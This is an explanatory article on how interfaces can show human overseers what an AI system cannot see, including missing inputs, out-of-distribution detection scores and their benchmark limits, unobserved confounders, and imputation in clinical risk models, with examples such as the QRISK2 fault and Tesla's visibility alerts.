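# Designing AI interfaces that show overseers what the system cannot see

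## What blind spots and missing inputs are, and who needs to know of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system's work and step in when it goes wrong. To do this well, they have to know what the system produced, what information it worked from, which relevant facts it never had, and which ones should have reached it but did not. The output alone seldom reveals these gaps, since a result based on incomplete information usually looks like any other.

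A fault in British general practice is a fairly mild example. The QRISK2 algorithm estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and family doctors weigh the estimate alongside whatever else they know about the patient. In SystmOne, a medical records program from the company TPP, the calculator could fill in its fields from the patient's record. In April 2016 TPP found that codes in the record did not match the calculator's properly. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports the company's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool and that errors in translating one coding scheme into another made the problem worse. Scores going back to 2009 may have been wrong, according to a notice published by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the history by hand avoided the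 error.

The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, said that the fault could raise or lower a score and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. TPP expected only a "handful" to have crossed a treatment threshold. Still, the fault lasted about seven years. It was hard to notice because a 12% risk calculated from a partial history looks exactly like one calculated from a full history.

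The doctor reading such a score is an overseer, a person whose job includes monitoring an AI system's work and intervening when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In this framework, "overseer" is a role, so one doctor can both use a tool and oversee it. The test of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. People can achieve this by taking over at the limits of the system's competence, by catching its errors or, most demandingly, by working with the system to do better than either would alone. Even taking over in time requires some idea of where the system's competence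 ends.

A blind spot is a lasting limit on what a system can perceive or know, such as a relevant fact that nobody ever gives it. A missing input is information that the system was meant to receive in a particular case but did not receive in usable form. The QRISK2 fault produced missing inputs, because the record held the diagnosis and the calculator had a field for it, but the diagnosis was lost between them. A fact the calculator had no field for would be a blind spot. Designers can describe a blind spot once, before anyone uses the system, but only a check on the particular case will find a missing input.

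### Five conditions behind a sound-looking output

The simplest case is a feature that nobody collects. A formula for predicting hospital readmission may have no field for whether the patient lives alone, even though the discharging nurse knows this. Researchers use the term "unobservable" for a feature that influences the outcome but is unavailable to the model, even if a person can see it.

A value that the system normally uses can also be missing in a particular case. The study *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* scored how ill patients were on admission from several measurements. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was available for 98.9% of patients, but bilirubin, a marker of liver function, was available for only 63.4%. The researchers gave missing measurements zero points, the same as a normal result, and they warn that the scores probably understate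 how ill the patients were. Patients with missing measurements are not necessarily healthy. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 surgical patients at one British hospital. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a reading that should have raised an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. Although these data come from a paper system at a single hospital, they are enough to make it risky to treat missing values as normal by default.

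Sometimes a value arrives but is stale or corrupt. For example, the field for this morning's potassium reading may hold last night's. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a subtler case from a biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The agents label, frame by frame, whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. One programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs without an error, and the plot looks plausible.

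An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the model's training data, though it can still be complete, up to date and correct. For example, a program that learned to find bleeding in adult brain scans may receive a small child's scan. Even if the scan is complete, the model has little basis for its answer.

Finally, the model may lack knowledge. A hospital assistant built on a language model may have to answer a question about a drug warning that appeared after its training ended. It can still produce a fluent answer, and Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the coherence of such outputs can mask weak grounding in evidence.

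A system's blind spots are the features it doesn't collect and the knowledge it lacks, while missing inputs are values that are absent, stale or corrupt. Out-of-distribution inputs don't fit neatly under either term, because the limits of the training data are lasting but whether an input falls outside them depends on that input.

### Why a confidence score need not reveal the gap

Many systems show a confidence score, usually a probability, beside the output. This score can be high even when something is missing, because the model computes it from the inputs it received and the patterns in its training data, which may contain no sign of the gap.

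An example with invented numbers shows the effect of an uncollected feature. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded values and 100 of them go on to have a heart attack. A well-made model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 10%. Now suppose 50 of them have a trait for which the record has no field, and 30 of those 50 have a heart attack. Their risk is 60%. The other 950 have 70 heart attacks, a risk of a little over 7%. The model would pass a calibration check, which tests whether events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, because 10% is the correct average. But for a patient with the trait, the model's estimate is too low by a factor of six.

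If the software fills in a missing bilirubin measurement with a normal value, its calculation and confidence are the same as for a patient whose bilirubin really was normal. A stale reading has the same effect. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the categories they have, with no share for "none of these", so they can give a confident diagnosis even for an OOD input such as a scan of the wrong body part. A language model's probabilities describe how likely the next words are given the words so far, not how well the evidence supports a statement.

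Designers can build a model whose uncertainty grows when an input is missing, but the model then needs another input indicating that it is missing. Gaube and colleagues accordingly list valid confidence estimates and signs of a mismatch between training and use as separate cues for an overseer.

### From detection to action

An interface that warns of gaps depends on a chain of six steps:

1. The system detects the gap.
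2. It reports the gap to the software that runs the display.
3. The display shows it.
4. The overseer notices it.
5. The overseer understands what it implies for the output.
6. The overseer acts, in time for the action to matter.

Gaube and colleagues give a similar account, with five preconditions for oversight. The right information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist.

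If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all six succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A weak early step also limits the later ones, so if the system detects 40% of gaps, even a perfect display can show only 40%.

A current US investigation of Tesla bears on nearly every step. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car while a human driver supervises, and relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has linked nine crashes, one fatal, to an alleged defect in that software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the impairment,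 gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In a follow-up letter of July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla knew about the effect on drivers' ability to notice and respond. It also asks how closely customers' beliefs about the system in poor visibility match what the system can do, and cites a public statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that may well misinterpret the alert. The questions concern an alleged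 defect, and the letter makes no finding that the colour or the chime contributed to any crash.

Overseers can bypass the chain if they see the gap for themselves. But a driver can see fog without knowing that the cameras cannot cope with it, and NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of this. Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman anticipated the problem in the late 2010s in *People and AI See Things Differently*. They argued that people in partly automated cars may assume the car perceives everything they can see. Many such cars at the time tracked moving objects but ignored stationary ones, which led to serious crashes, for instance with stopped fire engines. Amershi and colleagues expected that drivers who knew of this blind spot would be better able to take over in time, but they did not test this.

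Designers often put their effort into the last step, letting users intervene. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders favoured means of intervention, and to some extent control, over helping users understand the system and observe its work. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, but a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. Showing users everything does not solve this. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents and left a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words. A failed lookup in a log that long has technically been displayed, but few people would find it.

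Oversight accuracy is how well an overseer accepts sound outputs and rejects or corrects faulty ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output. An interface can reduce overreliance and still make oversight less accurate. Suppose 10 outputs in 100 are wrong. An overseer who accepts every output judges 90 correctly and overrelies on the AI 10 times. If constant warnings then lead the overseer to reject every output, overreliance falls to zero, but the overseer judges only 10 correctly.

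### Who needs to know

The person handling the case is not the only one who needs this information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist needs to know that a patient's earlier scans failed to load, while a developer needs to know that the share of patients without earlier scans has doubled since spring. A doctor would have struggled to spot the QRISK2 fault in one patient, but comparing automatic and hand-entered scores across many practices could have exposed it.

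These gaps can appear as soon as a model moves from development to live use. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside electronic medical records, was used to test 12 models on live data without letting the outputs influence care. On a standard measure of how well a model tells cases apart, the models generally scored several percentage points lower than on historical data. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that data which seemed available during development could not be reached in live use. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that performance figures alone will probably miss a shift in the inputs unless the model does far worse on some classes than on others. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends tracking the rate of missing data as well as performance.

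Hospitals seem to do little of this monitoring. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, participants described mostly ad hoc monitoring, and one chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". Where nobody monitors for patterns across cases, the job falls to the individual clinician, who is badly placed to spot them while looking at a single case.

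European law puts part of the duty on the companies that supply AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't mention blind spots or missing inputs by name, but "limitations" plainly covers blind spots, and "anomalies and malfunctions" seems to cover missing inputs.

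These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards meant to support the rules for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a challenge to define clear standards for when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

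## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an input resembles the data a model learned from, so it is part of the first step in the chain from gap to action.

Most detectors compute a score for each input that is meant to measure how familiar the input is. Before deployment, developers compute the same score for familiar inputs that they held back from training, and set a threshold that most of these inputs, usually 95%, pass. Once the model is in use, the system flags any input that falls short of the threshold, and can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person. At a 95% threshold, the system will flag about 5% of familiar inputs, however good the score is.

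### Four common scores

Take a classifier that sorts images into three classes. For each class it computes a raw number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the three logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and a low score flags the input. The method assumes that a model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and it remains competitive with much more elaborate methods.

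The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax throws away:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The detector flags inputs with high energy. This assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits overall, and therefore lower energy. There is some reason to expect this, because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains.

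Suppose one image produces the logits (5, 1, 0) and another produces (2, −2, −3). For the first, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The MSP is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1, or −5.02. For the second, the exponentials add up to 7.57, so the MSP is again 0.976, but the energy is −2.02. The second set of logits is the first with 3 subtracted from each. This raises the energy by 3 but leaves the MSP unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An energy threshold of −3 would therefore flag the second image and pass the first, while no MSP threshold could separate them.

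In the original paper on the method, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number had nearly equal top probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

The other two scores use the network's features, a list of numbers that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features h with the average features μᵢ of each familiar class:

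D(x) = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

S is the covariance matrix, which records how widely familiar features spread in each direction. Its inverse makes a given distance count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. If the features have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, an input 4 units from the nearest class average scores (4/4)² = 1 if it lies in the first direction and (4/1)² = 16 if it lies in the second. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a roughly bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and, in its common version, that these distributions all have the same shape.

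The nearest-neighbour distance drops the assumption about shape. Developers store the features of the training examples, and the software measures how far the new input lies from the k-th closest of them:

dₖ(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 50, the score is the distance to the 50th-closest stored example. The only assumption about where training examples lie is that familiar inputs have many nearby and unfamiliar ones do not, but developers have to store the training features and search them for every input. A large value of either distance flags the input. Both distances also assume that the network's features reflect whatever makes an input unfamiliar, which is often false.

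### From AUROC and FPR95 to an overseer's workload

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at the particular threshold an overseer uses.

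FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. The name, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positives", can mislead because researchers here count "familiar" as the positive result. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar input that the detector failed to flag, which most overseers would call a miss.

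Suppose an overseer has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It flags 60 of the 100 unfamiliar cases and misses 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar cases, which is 495. The overseer gets 555 flags, of which 60, or about 11%, are correct.

A better score would help only a little. Even a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar cases at this threshold would raise 595 flags, and only about 17% would be right, because the other 495 would come from familiar cases. The share of flags that are right depends much more on how common unfamiliar cases are. If there were 1,000 of them, the same detector with an FPR95 of 40% would raise 1,050 flags, and 600 of them, or 57%, would be right. Developers can also loosen the threshold so that 99% of familiar cases pass. That cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar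 cases, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Results depend heavily on the test. Most image benchmarks treat ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data and take unfamiliar images from elsewhere. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result from 21 detectors, all run on one strong classifier, for each of many test sets. The best FPR95 was 1.2% on plant photographs and 16.9% on NINCO, a set whose makers had checked it by hand for stray ImageNet classes. It was 65.0% on the paper's own new benchmark.

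That benchmark consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong in none of the 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had put each of them in one. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". The images are hard because they are ones that fooled the annotators. Across eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 any detector achieved was 64.4%. AUROC understates the difficulty. For the classifier in the comparison above, the best AUROC was similar on the new benchmark (84.2%) and an older set called IN1k-OOD (83.3%), but the best FPR95 was higher on the new benchmark (65.0%) than on IN1k-OOD (48.2%).

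No single score is best on every test set, either. For one ImageNet classifier, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 56.6% for energy and 59.9% for MSP over four test sets. But on the iNaturalist set of plant and animal photographs, MSP did far better, with 40.9% against 65.0% for energy. Energy's advantage in the worked example therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of unfamiliar image.

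Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, let a detector compare an image with the names of familiar classes and also with names of things outside them. Even without the outside names, CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, had an average FPR95 of 32.9% in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025), compared with 52.6% for the best image-only method. The gain shrinks when the unfamiliar images are close to familiar ones. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an FPR95 of 24.9% on distant images and 58.9% on near ones for LAPT, a detector that needs training.

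On the 655 mislabelled images, the best vision-language model had an FPR95 of 71.8% without names for unfamiliar classes. The figure fell to 51.3% when Rozumnyi and colleagues used a large language model to name 20 closely related classes for each familiar one, and to 6.0% when they supplied the true names of the objects. So the model could tell the images apart well enough when given the right names, but in practice nobody has a list of the unfamiliar objects that will appear.

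Text raises a different problem, because a document is a sequence and most scores need a single list of numbers. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a summarisation model trained on BBC news. The Mahalanobis distance picked out casual dialogues almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.2%, but its FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 92.2%, barely better than guessing. This is partly because the standard method averages the features of all the words. For example, if a familiar text has two words with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to (0, 0), so the averages don't distinguish them. AP-OOD instead learns how to weight the words, which lowered the FPR95 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles to 12.9%. Its average FPR95 over four kinds of text was 4.7%.

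The same method did much worse on translation from English to French. Its best average FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable the output is under the model. Of the eight test sets, AP-OOD had its highest FPR95 on newstest2014, a set of news text, at 94.2%, which is close to guessing. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, had the lowest FPR95 on that set, at 85.4%.

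With general-purpose language models, it is unclear what counts as "familiar". Hofmann and colleagues point out that companies often keep the training data secret, the data cover an enormous range, and training runs through several phases with different material. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models of the LLaMA family can detect OOD text without further training, and that training on the familiar data improves their detection. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next word as a classification and applies OOD scores to it to flag wrong answers in reasoning tasks. These flags may be more useful to an overseer than a verdict on the input, but they do not show that the input is OOD, because a model can also answer familiar questions wrongly.

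The table applies some of these rates to the overseer with 10,000 cases, 100 of them unfamiliar.

| Test | FPR95 | Unfamiliar cases flagged | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, average (Hofmann and colleagues) | 4.7% | 95 | 590 | 16% |
| Images, CLIP average (*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*) | 32.9% | 67 | 562 | 12% |
| Mislabelled images, with names of close relatives (Rozumnyi and colleagues) | 51.3% | 49 | 544 | 9% |
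| Mislabelled images, best ordinary classifier (Rozumnyi and colleagues) | 64.4% | 36 | 531 | 7% |
| Translation, average (Hofmann and colleagues) | 70.4% | 30 | 525 | 6% |

These tests measured only the detectors, and no overseer saw a flag in any of them. The results therefore give an upper limit on how many unfamiliar cases flags could bring to an overseer's attention, but they don't show what the overseer would do.

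Some published figures are probably too high as well. Developers often fit a detector using sample OOD data, then test it on other samples from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested such detectors on whole collections not used in the fitting. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the AUROC of a simple linear detector dropped from 98.9% to 91.7%, while a score that needed no fitting reached 89.1%. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, the linear detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the unfitted score's 80.8%. The linear detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set caused no such inflation, so the problem lies with more flexible fits. The lower figures are the relevant ones for overseers, because their unfamiliar cases will generally come from sources that no developer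 had.

### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores of the same kind will not solve the problem. MSP and energy measure the model's uncertainty about which familiar class to choose. The two distances measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution from the training data. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what an aeroplane looks like, and if an aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it as one or the other with high confidence.

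A model's uncertainty about its answer doesn't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, and a good model should be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, logit scores distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce confident answers. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of the logit scores was above 60%.

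Detectors that rely on a network's features fail when those features leave out the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. To find out how much of the error a better formula could remove, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tried, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test set, a gap that no score based on those features could close.

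Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, had an FPR95 above 95% on another collection, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so the model may well have answered many of the unflagged pairs correctly.

One remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. In one test, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "anything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Another remedy, training the model to be unsure about a large set of outside images, improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

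The scores are still useful despite this argument. In benchmarks, they separate distant inputs from the training data quite well, and larger models trained on more varied data do better. Because of the argument, though, designers should describe a flag only as a sign of low confidence or unusual features. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence about whether an input resembles the training data.

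### Close to familiar, or unfamiliar in the wrong way

Medical images complicate the usual view that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble familiar ones, though the mislabelled ImageNet images fit it well. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, than for black ink, which does not. Recolouring the colour charts by computer produced similar differences, so the result was not due only to something else about the photographs with red marks.

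The covariance matrix probably explains this. Skin photographs vary a lot in colour, so the features have a large spread along the colour directions, and the formula discounts distance along them. A big change in colour can therefore add little to the score, as in the first direction of the earlier example, where 4 units scored only 1. Consistent with this, detectors that use features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the mark's colour did not match the lesion, while those that use the model's outputs lost 1.5.

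These misses matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 points on photographs with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink. An overseer would have seen the ink at once and might reasonably have assumed that the detector had picked it up too.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

A flag can also correctly identify an unusual input and still waste the overseer's time. If a hospital buys a new scanner, every image may look slightly different, even though the model reads the images as well as before. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When to Trust a PFN* for models that work on tables of data, such as census or patient records. They tested batches of 128 cases, which is closer to monitoring a system over many cases than to checking one patient. They called a change harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points.

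On one set of census records, the model was about 9 points more accurate on the changed data than on the original. MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance still raised an alarm on essentially every batch, and all of these alarms were false as warnings of worse performance.

The researchers' own detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its answers on the new batch while still answering a set of known cases correctly. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the known cases, so CALD uses the ease of retraining as its score. It raised no alarm on the census records and caught most of the harmful changes. But on a set of bank marketing records, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, it raised an alarm on nearly every batch. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor based on features alone can match its alarms perfectly to the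 harm, because the harm depends on whether the new cases fall where the model makes mistakes, and finding that out requires correct answers to compare with.

### When every visible input looks ordinary

The remaining failure occurs when something the system cannot observe changes the outcome without changing any input. No improvement to the score can fix this.

In the earlier example, 1,000 patients have the same record, x, and 50 of them have a trait, z, that the record has no field for. Any OOD score is calculated from x using the trained model and perhaps its training data, so all 1,000 patients get the same score. The detector must therefore flag all of them or none, and it can't single out the 50 whose risk is 60%. This holds for MSP, energy, both distances and any future score that uses only x.

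The same goes for changes over time. The risk that a well-made model learns for these patients is an average over the hidden trait, a relation that Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, take as their starting point:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z|x), summed over the values of z

When 5% of the patients carry the trait, the average is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 10%. If the clinic starts serving a new neighbourhood where 30% carry it, the true average becomes 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.074, or about 23%. The records look the same as before, so the model still estimates 10% and the scores do not change.

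Monitoring whole batches doesn't get around this. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of scores does too, so a monitor that raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary batches will raise one on 5% of the harmful ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats, but the pictures stay the same and so can't reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states the general result that new inputs determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine how inputs relate to outcomes, which they don't do without further assumptions.

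In an experiment, Nguyen and colleagues swapped around the correct answers in ten datasets and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value on the original data. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the researchers' sampling had slightly altered the inputs.

That exception offers some hope in practice, because hidden factors often leave traces in the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (2025) describes how a shift in one unobserved variable can alter the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them at once. Patients from the new neighbourhood might also be younger or have shorter records, and a detector could pick that up. But it would be detecting the age or the short records, so it would miss a patient with the trait whose record looked like everyone else's. It can also miss an absent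 measurement if the software has already replaced it with a typical value.

To catch a case that is unusual in a way x doesn't record, the system needs information from outside x. Recorded outcomes can supply it, though they may arrive months too late to help the patient. Developers can add a field for the missing trait once they know that it matters. Otherwise, someone who can observe the trait directly has to catch the case. A discharging nurse may know that a patient lives alone, for example, but will get no flag indicating that the model lacks this information.

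## How models fill in an input that is absent

A formula that multiplies a patient's blood pressure by a weight needs a number for blood pressure. If that number is missing, the software can either withhold the prediction or estimate the missing value. Withholding is often impractical. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that calculated a patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The tool ran when the patient was already under anaesthetic and the physician could no longer fill in a missing detail, so its developers built further models to estimate missing values immediately.

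Imputation replaces an absent value with an estimate based on the values that are present. The simplest methods use a constant, such as zero or the average of earlier patients. Another method carries the patient's last result forward. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* does this because clinicians often do the same. Joint modelling imputation is more elaborate. It stores the averages of all the measurements and how they vary together, then works out which values are likely given the patient's age, weight and so on. Single imputation keeps only one estimate, which the model handles exactly like a measurement. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values and runs the model on each, which gives a spread of predictions.

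A missing-value indicator is an extra input, set to 1 when a value is absent and 0 when it is present, so the model can learn what the absence itself predicts.

### What a displayed 21% can hide

Suppose a patient's risk of a heart attack is 12% if an absent test result is normal and 55% if it is high. Among patients with the same record, the result is normal with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2. As with the hidden trait in the earlier example, the best single prediction is the average weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.206, or about 21%. Unlike in that example, the software can identify which input is absent, so it could show the overseer both possible risks and their probabilities as well as the average.

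The 21% is a correct average, since about 21 in 100 such patients will have a heart attack, but each patient's risk is either 12% or 55%, depending on the test result. If doctors treat everyone above 30%, none of these patients get treatment, although one in five has a risk of 55%. If doctors treat everyone above 20%, all of them get treatment, although four in five have a risk of only 12%. In both cases the doctor would do best to get the test done, but a display showing only "21%" doesn't indicate that the result could change the decision. A display showing "21% without the test: 12% if normal, 55% if high" would make this clear.

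Single imputation can hide even more. If the software fills in the most likely result, it shows 12%. If it codes normal as 0 and high as 1 and fills in the average, 0.2, a logistic regression model shows 17%, because its risk curve isn't a straight line. Multiple imputation gives 21% on average and can also show the range. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which covers hospital patients with COVID-19, makes five draws for each missing value and proposes reporting the range of risks beside the average. But five draws may be too few for a display. In the example, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five come out normal, and the doctor would then see 12% with no spread. With 20 draws, the chance is about 1%.

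### Why the value is absent

All of this assumes that the software has the right probabilities for the absent value, and whether it does depends on why the value is absent. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* describes three standard cases. Values are missing completely at random if, say, someone drops a test tube. They are missing at random if the chance of absence depends only on things the record contains, for example if younger people have their blood pressure taken less often and the record gives their age. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the absent value itself, for example if high blood pressure gives people headaches that make them miss the appointment.

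Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect an abnormal result, so untested patients are often healthier. Suppose only 5% of untested patients in the example would have a high result. Their average risk is then 0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 14%, so the 21% estimate is too high. This is one reason *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a protocol for a tool that predicts blood clots, gives "missing/unknown" its own category for some inputs. A model with a missing-value indicator can learn the 14% from past records.

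But the indicator records only that the value is absent. If the laboratory's connection fails one morning, patients whose doctors were concerned enough to order the test will also have no result, and the model will still show 14% for them. An overseer would benefit from seeing both the gap and the reason for it, since "not ordered" and "ordered but not received" call for different corrections.

Missing values can also be associated with higher risk, as they were in the incomplete sets of vital signs that Clifton and colleagues examined. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* makes a similar argument about the American Heart Association's current risk equations, which need laboratory values that disadvantaged patients often lack. Those values are probably missing for reasons connected with the patients' risk, and standard imputation can't correct for that.

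### How good the estimates are

Estimating a missing value for the individual patient usually works somewhat better than filling in an average. In *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2021), joint modelling gave a calibration slope (ideally 1) of 1.01, against 0.92 for filling in the mean. Calibration worsened when the stored averages came from a different group of patients, so a hospital that buys such a tool may need to refit it. For the average patient, the choice of method may not matter much. In *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (2022), Berkelmans, Read and colleagues found that filling in the median did about as well as more complex methods in heart-risk models, unless a key value such as age was missing.

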